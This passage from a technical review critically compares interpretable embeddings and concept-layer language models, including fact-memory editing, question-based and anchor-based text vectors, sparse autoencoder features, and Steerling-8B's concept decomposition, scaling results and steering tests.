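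No shared experiment has tested how much this flexibility raises or lowers accuracy. Onoe and Durrett evaluated their vectors on coreference and disambiguation, and Févry and colleagues mainly on question answering. Both used data from UFET, but Févry and colleagues predicted only its nine general types.

A type vector is also easier to read, because it shows the information directly, such as a value of 0.9 on "disease". The entity model shows the name "Charles Darwin", but the 256 numbers stored under that name are as unreadable as any dense vector. Nobody can tell by looking at them whether they include Darwin's birthplace, or correct it if it is wrong.

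### Editing a stored fact

Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Facts as Experts*, addressed this problem with a second memory, which contains 1.54 million facts from the database Wikidata. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Charles Darwin", "born in" and "United Kingdom". For the question "Where was Charles Darwin born?", the model looks for the best match among the pairs of subject and relation, and the memory returns the vector of the object. The model then combines two vectors:

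q = λc + (1 − λ)f

The network computes the vector c from the question and gets f from the fact memory. The weight λ is the model's estimated probability that no stored fact fits. The answer is the entity whose vector has the highest dot product with q.

People can read these facts as statements and change them without retraining the network. Verga, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptable and Interpretable Neural Memory Over Symbolic Knowledge*, first tested adding facts. They removed the relevant facts from the memory, and removed from the training data every passage that mentioned both the question's entity and its answer. The model then answered 38.7% of the questions in FreebaseQA correctly. Putting the facts into the memory afterwards raised this to 48.0%, compared with 56.5% for a model with nothing removed, so the added facts recovered just over half of the loss. On WebQuestionsSP,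 they recovered most of the loss, raising accuracy from 32.3% to 39.2%, compared with 40.7% with nothing removed.

Changing a fact the network has already learned is harder. In 2020, Verga and colleagues replaced the answer to every FreebaseQA question with a plausible alternative and edited the memory to match. The model gave the new answer only 30% of the time, which they attributed to the conflict between the edited facts and the knowledge in the network's parameters.

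Such a conflict can arise because an edit changes f but not c. Suppose c gives the old answer a score of 4 and the new one 0, while f gives the old answer 0 and the new one 3. The formula combines these into 4λ for the old answer and 3(1 − λ) for the new one, so the new answer scores higher only if λ is below 3/7, or about 0.43.

The 2021 version did better, giving the new answer 54.5% of the time when Verga and colleagues replaced only the facts connecting the question's entity to the old answer. The figure rose to 70.3% when they also deleted every other fact about either entity. It would be odd to maintain a real database that way, since correcting a country's head of government would mean deleting the facts about its capital and neighbours. The 54.5% is closer to what a user could expect, and it means almost half of the corrections didn't produce the intended answer.

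ItsIRL has a related weakness, because the types left unedited may still contain the information that an edit was supposed to remove. Editing facts has a practical advantage, though, because a changed fact stays in the memory for all later questions and the editor only needs to know the fact. Changing a type value corrects only one mention, and the editor has to know that the model misclassified it.

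### Yes-or-no questions

A dimension can also stand for a yes-or-no question about the text. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "A study shows that exercise is good for health." The answers to "Is it about health?", "Is it about politics?" and "Does it describe research?" are yes, no and yes, so the vector is (1, 0, 1). The dot product of two such vectors is the number of questions whose answer is yes for both texts, and a person can read those questions as the reasons for the similarity.

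Benara and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 with QA-Emb, in which a language model writes questions for a particular task based on examples from it. In 2025, Sun and colleagues introduced CQG-MBQA, which is meant to produce questions that suit any text. It sorts a large collection of texts into clusters and asks a language model for questions whose answer is yes for texts in one cluster and no for texts outside it.

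Having a large language model answer 10,000 questions about every text would be very expensive, so CQG-MBQA uses the language model only to produce training data. Oda and colleagues follow the same procedure. For each question, they collect the language model's answers for 100 texts: 50 from the question's own cluster, 30 from the nearest clusters and 20 from elsewhere. They then train a small model for each question to predict the answer from the text's dense vector.

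This makes the method more like a type layer than it first appears. If a language model answers the questions directly, their wording affects every answer. In the version trained on labelled examples, the wording matters only while the language model is labelling them. After that, each dimension is computed from a dense vector, like a type, and may represent something slightly different from the answer to the question.

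Another complication is the cut-off for counting an answer as "yes", which worked best at about 0.3 in all three tasks that Oda and colleagues tested. A dimension can then be 1 even when the probability of "no" is more than twice that of "yes". They warn that a low cut-off can produce answers that a human reader would disagree with. A type vector avoids this problem by storing the 0.3 itself instead of converting it to 1.

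Two similar texts may share too many yes answers for anyone to read, so Oda and colleagues arranged the questions in levels. They divided 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, then split every cluster into five in each of three rounds. The second level has 861 questions, the third 3,462 and the fourth 13,914. They linked each specific question to a more general one from the level above, using a model that estimates whether one statement implies another. Readers see the general questions, while the program still compares texts using the specific ones.

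The fourth level performed only slightly better than the third but gave people many more questions to read. Replacing specific questions with general ones shortened the list without affecting performance, because the replacement changes only what the reader sees. But the explanation becomes less exact. If two texts match because both concern heart surgery, a reader might learn only that both concern health.

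New entities cause few problems here, since the answer to "Is it about medicine?" can still be yes for a text about an unfamiliar drug. But these vectors describe whole texts. Describing a single mention would require questions about that mention, such as "Is Ajax a football club in this sentence?", which would be very close to entity types.

### Similarity to sample texts

In *LDIR*, Wang, Shen and Huang (2025) use existing texts in place of questions. Each dimension gives the cosine similarity between the new text and one of 200 or 500 fixed "anchor" texts. To cover a wide range of subjects, they choose anchors whose dense vectors are as far apart as possible. The resulting vectors are short but dense, since a text usually has some similarity to every anchor.

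Wang and colleagues compared several readable text vectors on seven standard tests of sentence similarity. The scores below are average rank correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Dimensions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 28,996 | 56.2 |
| QA-Emb | 10,654 | 65.2 |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 77.6 |
| LDIR with 200 anchors | 200 | 82.0 |
| LDIR with 500 anchors | 500 | 82.8 |
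| AnglE, the dense encoder behind these LDIR vectors | 1,024 | 85.9 |

The type vectors have no scores on these seven tests, and the squared errors on BIOSSES aren't comparable. ESA's correlation of 0.72 comes from different texts, so it doesn't belong in the table either.

LDIR loses only about three points compared with its dense encoder, but this may have little to do with the anchors' meaning. If u is the text's dense vector, scaled to length 1, and each row of the matrix A is the scaled vector of an anchor, then the whole LDIR vector is

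s = A u.

The scores in s measure the original vector u along 500 directions. With 1,024 linearly independent anchors, s would determine u exactly, just as the scores in a type layer determine the dense vector behind them. Replacing the anchors with 500 random directions would be a useful control. The encoder also matters a great deal. With SBERT instead, LDIR scored 78.6, only one point above CQG-MBQA.

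The loss was larger in document retrieval, where LDIR scored 46.7 and AnglE 56.2. BM25, a traditional word-matching method, scored 43.2.

The anchors are also harder to interpret than questions. A similarity of 0.83 to a report of a cup final could come from the sport, the style of writing or the mention of a Dutch city. Wang and colleagues rate LDIR's interpretability as medium and that of the question-based methods as high. LDIR accepts any text, but it can't distinguish a new entity from similar ones unless the encoder does.

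### Features named after training

In all the methods so far, the name or the sample text comes first. The features of a sparse autoencoder get their names only after training. The network turns a dense vector x into a much longer vector a, then rebuilds x from it as closely as possible:

a = f(W x + b),  x̂ = V a + d

Each position in a is a feature, and the function f leaves only a few of them above zero.

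Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to E5, a widely used sentence encoder. The autoencoder has 12,288 features and keeps 32 for each sentence, which were enough to reproduce about 93% of the variation in E5's vectors. One feature responds to the punk band the Ramones, so an autoencoder can develop a dimension for an individual entity without being given a list of entities.

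Another feature responds to Ajax the football club, Ajax the warship and Ajax the Greek hero. An entity memory would have a separate entry for each, and a type layer should give them different types. A different feature responds to both Rosetta, which is translation software, and Rosemont Elementary, a school, which suggests that it follows spelling. Similar spellings seem to have caused errors in the biomedical type model too. In a type layer, a dimension that follows spelling is misleading because it is named after a type. A sparse autoencoder's feature can be named accurately, for example "words beginning with Rose", but that doesn't make it more useful.

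Shin and Kim also edited the features. They searched for sentences similar to one about updated safety guidelines for operators of heavy machinery, then set the feature "Industrial Safety" to zero. The top result fell to ninth place, and sentences about regulations moved up. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such edits work.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a much larger model to analyse collections of documents. They passed each document through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest value each of 65,536 features reached in the text. They then compared how often features occurred in different chatbots' answers, and found that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in questions about 20 percentage points more often than other leading models. Finding such differences with a language model alone cost two to eight times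 as much.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten unusual texts, including some in Croatian and full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The features revealed these odd combinations, whereas a language model that read the documents found them only some of the time, depending on their order. These are good results for exploring data, where a person checks each finding afterwards. They don't show that every feature has the right name, and the researchers had to rename the 200 most important features before comparing the chatbots.

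Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, explains that features often need new names because ready-made ones tend to be poor when the new texts differ from those on which the autoencoder trained. Carlson's method, designed for economists who analyse survey answers, has a language model write a new name based on the researcher's own texts and then tests the name on held-out texts. A feature's name may therefore change from one study to the next, whereas an entity type keeps the same name across studies, though it may not fit all of them equally well.

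Carlson also deals with a statistical problem that affects any vector with thousands of named dimensions. If a researcher compares two groups of texts on 10,000 features that don't really differ, and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive for each, about 500 features will appear to differ by chance. Carlson's procedure limits the probability of getting more than a chosen number of false positives. Comparing types between BIER's right and wrong answers carries the same risk.

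None of this work includes accuracy figures that can be compared directly with those for type vectors. Tests of the features themselves also need careful interpretation, because in several of them autoencoders with partly random features did nearly as well as fully trained ones.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features that indicate whether a language model recognises an entity as one it can recall facts about, which no list of types or entities would include. Artificially activating the feature for unknown entities made a chat model refuse to answer questions about familiar ones, while activating the feature for known entities made it invent details about unfamiliar ones. A similar signal would be valuable next to a type vector, because a value of 0.9 on "tennis player" doesn't show whether the encoder inferred the type from the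 sentence or recalled it from Wikipedia.

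## What does a layer of named concepts cost in a large generative model?

A model that generates text has to choose every word and punctuation mark, including proper names, and no list of named concepts covers everything it needs for that. Researchers who build concept layers into such models therefore include a second route for information that has no named concept. With both routes, the models perform somewhat worse than ordinary ones, though the difference may shrink as they grow. The published figures don't show how much of their performance depends on the named concepts.

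### From classifying to generating

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built one concept layer for classifying text and another for generating it. For classification, they asked ChatGPT to suggest concepts for every class in a dataset, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews, yielding between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset. A sentence encoder scored each text on each concept by the dot product of their vectors. Sun and colleagues then trained RoBERTa with a concept layer to reproduce these scores and added a linear classifier that predicts the class from the concepts.

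| Dataset | Concept layer | Concept layer, corrected scores | Ordinary RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The correction in the third column removes nearly all of the loss, but it uses the correct class labels. It sets a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT suggested that concept for a class other than the text's own. For example, if a report on a football club's finances is labeled "sports", all its business concepts are set to zero, including the true ones. Only concepts from the correct class can then have non-zero scores, so the layer learns the classes along with the concepts. The uncorrected scores give a fairer estimate of the loss, about one to five points.

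Crowd workers rated how well a concept's name fitted the texts that scored highest on it, and gave the corrected layer an average of 4.12 out of 5. The correction pushes texts like the football club's report down the ranking for a business concept, so the workers wouldn't have seen that report there.

For generation, Sun and colleagues used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and placed a layer of unnamed dimensions beside the concept layer. A final linear layer uses both to score every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Gao and colleagues class this as a hybrid design. The unnamed dimensions are meant to reduce what they call the alignment tax, the capacity a model can lose when its representations have to match human concepts.

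The final layer could rely on the unnamed dimensions and ignore the concepts. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed dimensions, while training those dimensions to make the classifier assign every concept equal probability. They then set one concept to 100 and the others to 0 and generated text with the model. On AG News, the text matched the chosen topic 85% of the time, compared with 52% for a model without this adversarial training. On DBpedia, the figures were 76% and 21%.

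Sun and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a separate copy of Llama 3 assigns the generated text a higher probability. The model with the concept layer had slightly better perplexity than an ordinary fine-tuned model on DBpedia (37.6 against 41.5) and worse perplexity on the other three datasets, with the largest relative gap on Yelp (13.0 against 6.6). They consider these differences unimportant because the perplexity of text that isn't fluent can reach about 500. That is reasonable for grammar, but the test doesn't measure what the model knows. The concepts were also only the classes in each dataset, at most 14, so the experiment is little guide to how thousands of concepts would affect a model.

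### Topics instead of types

Steerling-8B has 33,732 concepts. To create them, Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, usually of about 150 tokens, and had the language model Mistral-Small attach short tags to each. They sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had Mistral-Small name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a much smaller model, the annotator, to assign the resulting concepts, and used it to label the whole training corpus of about 11 billion chunks.

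These concepts are mostly topics, with about 80 for tone and a few dozen for demographic groups and other categories. They describe a passage, whereas an entity type describes one thing mentioned in it. In one sample chunk, the cartoon hero Ash and his friends meet a fisherman named Rodman. The chunk's tags include "anime", "storytelling", "casual" and "fishing-techniques". A type layer would produce separate vectors for Ash and Rodman, and only Rodman's should have a high value on "fisherman". Steerling-8B is a useful test of the drawbacks of having tens of thousands of named dimensions in a large model, though it can't replace a type layer.

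The labels are only moderately accurate. Mistral-Small rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the annotator's concepts were present in new chunks, and the average was 2.94. A rating of 3 means "moderately present", and a 2, which Madsen and colleagues count as a success, means a weak or tangential connection. The concepts derived directly from the tags averaged 3.50.

### An exact split of every score

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Instead of writing strictly from left to right, it fills in masked tokens within blocks of 64. For each position, the main network computes a hidden state h, a dense vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would multiply h by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

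k = σ(f(h)),  u = σ(g(h))

k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ,  û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ,  ε = h − k̂ − û

The small networks f and g compute a value between 0 and 1 for each concept. The vector k holds the values of the named concepts. The vector u holds those of 101,196 unnamed ones, which the model learns without labels. Each concept also has its own learned vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, and the sums k̂ and û combine these vectors according to the values. The residual ε is whatever remains. Since the last step is only a multiplication, the score of a token y splits in the same way:

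ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose that h is (1.6, 0.6), made up of a named part (1, 0), an unnamed part (0.5, 1) and a residual (0.1, −0.4). If the word "goal" has the row (2, 1) in W, the three parts contribute 2, 2 and −0.2, for a total score of 3.8. The named part divides further into one contribution per concept, so a person can read off how much "football" added to the score for "goal". (The word's probability also depends on the scores of all the other words.)

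The dot products of the older type-vector models also allow such a split, but ItsIRL's nonlinear decoder does not. An exact split is easy to get, though, when one part is defined as the remainder. If somebody replaced all the named concepts' vectors with random ones, ε would change to compensate, and the three parts would still add up to h exactly but explain nothing. Because ε keeps whatever the concepts miss, the layer doesn't force the model to discard any information when it is in use. Any loss in performance therefore has to come from training, as does the concepts' meaning.

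### How the concepts get their meaning

The labels apply to whole chunks, but the model computes concept values for single tokens. Madsen and colleagues bridge this gap by computing the probability that a concept c occurs at least once among the masked tokens of a chunk:

k_c^chunk = 1 − Πₜ (1 − k_c,t)

Training compares the passage's value for each named concept with the label, using the same binary cross-entropy as a type layer, averaged over all the concepts. The formula for the passage's value doesn't require the model to find the right words, because one token with a value of 0.63 gives about the same result as 100 tokens with a value of 0.01 each (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The value at a particular word is therefore less trustworthy than the value for the passage.

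The unnamed concepts learn to represent what the named ones leave over. If k̂* is the named part computed from the correct labels, the reconstruction loss is the average of

‖û − (h − k̂*)‖²

over the masked tokens. An independence loss discourages the unnamed part from repeating the named part. It penalises the covariance between every number in k̂ and every number in û, so it detects only linear relations. If a number in k̂ is equally often 1, 0 and −1, and a number in û is always its square, their covariance is zero although the first determines the second. Madsen and colleagues chose a linear penalty because the parts combine by addition, but this means that a low loss can't rule out shared information.

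The complete loss adds these terms, with equal weights, to the ordinary loss for predicting masked tokens:

L = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

Training a model to predict tokens also pushes extra information into the named concepts, a problem known as leakage in other concept models. To guard against this, Madsen and colleagues began pre-training with the correct labels in place of the predicted values, then gradually reduced the use of correct labels to half of the time. In a trial with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, reducing it to zero left performance unchanged, but the agreement between the concepts' names and the words they promote stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 instead of rising to 3.7.

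### Parameters and labels

The layer adds little to the size of a large model. The named concepts need two matrices, each with 33,732 rows of 4,096 numbers, for a total of about 276 million parameters. The unnamed concepts add much less because the model stores their vectors in compressed form. Together they make up about 4% of an 8-billion-parameter model. The share was 89% in the smallest model that Madsen and colleagues trained, which had a main network of roughly 10 million parameters.

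This share falls in larger models because the concept matrices grow in proportion to the length of h, while the main network grows roughly with the square of that length times the number of layers. Madsen and colleagues expect the share to drop below 1% in the largest models. That estimate assumes a fixed list of concepts, but they also hope to expand the list to millions. With a million named concepts, the same two matrices would have about 8 billion parameters, doubling the size of Steerling-8B.

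Labelling the corpus also took fairly little compute. Running the 0.6-billion-parameter annotator over 1.5 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token. That is about 2% of the 7.6 × 10²² operations used to train Steerling-8B.

### Does the loss in performance shrink with scale?

To measure the effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the layer, both diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right ones. For each compute budget C, they estimated the lowest loss L* that a model of the best size would reach, then fitted a power law, L* = a·C^α. A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. From a second fit, they estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data:

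| Models | α | Remaining loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, no layer | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right, with layer | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion, no layer | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, with layer | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss of the diffusion models by about 15% with the layer and 11% without it. For left-to-right models, the figures are 15% and 13%. Madsen and colleagues describe the layer's penalty as a small, fixed offset in the scaling exponents, which determine these rates. Because the exponents differ, the gap in loss changes with compute, and here the models with the layer are catching up.

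They also give a good reason not to extend this trend very far. The smallest models with the layer do badly because the concept list takes up most of their parameters. This handicap fades as the models grow, and the trend has no reason to continue once it is gone. The intervals are far too wide to support the last column's implication that very large models predict text better with a concept layer than without one.

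The experiment also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues mention. The largest budget in the comparison is 17 times the smallest for models without the layer, and 31 times for models with it. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets, and Madsen and colleagues trained no model of that size without the layer.

The paper's fit predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 against a measured 2.72. This shows that the loss of models with the layer is predictable, but measuring how much the layer adds to the loss would require a matching model without it, which is missing. If 2.66 is the lowest loss a diffusion model without the layer can reach, the matching model's loss could be at most 0.06 lower than Steerling-8B's. At the lower end of the interval, 1.95, the difference could be as large as 0.77. The paper plots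 the losses of the small models but doesn't tabulate them at equal compute, so a reader can compare the slopes more precisely than the gap between models with and without the layer.

### Benchmarks

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. These are the average scores before and after the models learned to follow instructions:

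| Model | Before (7 tests) | After (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B is about 11% below the average of the other six models in the first column and 26% below the average of the five models listed in the second. Some of the difference between the columns may come from the different tests and from how each team tuned its model, but the description "within 10%" is fair only for the first column.

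Neither column isolates the effect of the layer. LLaDA is also a diffusion model and scores ten points higher before instruction tuning, but it was trained with more compute and on different data. Steerling-8B's training also had problems unrelated to its concepts. Late in pre-training, the schedule masked so many tokens that the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell about a quarter from its peak. The corpus contained too little mathematics and code. A second training stage with 150 billion tokens, which Madsen and colleagues call mid-training, raised the MMLU score from about 30% to 46% and the score on a test of school mathematics from 14% to 44%.

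In a smaller experiment, Madsen and colleagues removed the residual from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so that everything had to pass through named or unnamed concepts. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation, was about 31% instead of 36%, where chance is 25%. They report no version that used only the named concepts, which would be the closest equivalent of ItsIRL and would presumably lose much more accuracy.

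### How much passes through the named concepts?

The figure that seems to answer this is the concept contribution, which was 0.876 for Steerling-8B after mid-training:

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

The numerator includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one. In the example with "goal", the contribution is 4 / 4.2, or about 95%. It would still be 95% if the named concepts had contributed 0.1 and the unnamed ones 3.9. The 0.876 therefore means that the residual accounts for about 12% of the total, and the named concepts could account for most of the rest or almost none of it. Madsen and colleagues give no figure for the named concepts alone, although calculating it would only require leaving |û · W_y| out of the numerator.

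Using absolute values can also understate the residual's effect on the final score. If the named part adds 10 to a score, the unnamed part subtracts 9 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is again 95%, but half of the final score of 2 comes from the residual.

Readers would have less trouble with the number of concepts. Since mid-training, the model has used only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones for each token. A person could look through 32 names for one token, but not for every token of a long answer.

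### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues conclude that their models become easier to understand as they grow, because all four of their measures improve with compute in the small models. These improvements are weaker evidence than they seem, for reasons that differ by measure.

Concept contribution can rise without any change in the named concepts. The unnamed concepts are trained to reproduce what the named concepts leave over, and a larger model should do this better, which shrinks the residual. Madsen and colleagues also switch off the residual at random during training so that the model can work without it. A higher contribution is a sign that this training works, but it may only mean that unnamed concepts have replaced an unnamed residual.

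Known concept alignment is the measure closest to the meaning of the names. Multiplying a concept's vector by W gives the tokens it promotes most, and Mistral-Small rates from 1 to 5 how well these tokens fit the name. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77, between "partially represent" and "mostly represent". The trial model with 1.5 billion parameters had already reached about 3.7 with less than a hundredth of the compute. During Steerling-8B's pre-training, the rating peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell to 3.73. Mistral-Small had also written the tags and named the concepts, so a different judge would have been a better check.

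Whether the named and unnamed parts of Steerling-8B are more or less independent than expected depends on which fitted curve is used. Madsen and colleagues extrapolated from compute alone and predicted an independence loss of 2.16, so the measured 1.55 looked better than expected. Their other fit, which treats model size and training data separately and matches the small models more closely, predicted 0.62, which would mean the two parts overlap much more than predicted. After instruction tuning, the loss rose to 2.86.

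The last measure is the concept loss, which was 0.002. It looks tiny because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. In the annotator's test data, a chunk had about 8.3 concepts. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, p = 8.3 / 33,732, would have an average loss of

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) ≈ 0.0023

The data used for Steerling-8B may have a different number of labels, and the published figure is rounded, so the model could be considerably better than this. But 0.002 by itself is not evidence that the model recognises concepts well.

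### Steering

Each named concept has its own vector, so Madsen and colleagues can push the model towards a topic by adding the scaled vector to the hidden states of the main network's later layers. This happens before the concept module, so the effect on the output isn't simply one term in the exact split.

The test used 72 random concepts. Mistral-Small rated how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well it read, each from 0 to 2. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either average is low.

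| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pre-training | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after pre-training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pre-training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pre-training, steering failed to activate about a third of the concepts at any strength, mostly less frequent ones. The model had not been trained with such interventions, so Madsen and colleagues added concept vectors during mid-training and rewarded the model for activating the concept and choosing words typical of it. In a separate trial, this hardly affected benchmark scores. After mid-training, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting had before it, but the text still read worse, and the combined score was about the same. They report no result for prompting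 the mid-trained model, though prompting may also have improved.

Steering towards a topic is easier than correcting a mistake. The labels mostly record what a passage is about, and a message about chest pain has the same topic whether or not the patient is in danger. This may be why Basu and colleagues had no success editing Steerling-8B's hazard concepts.
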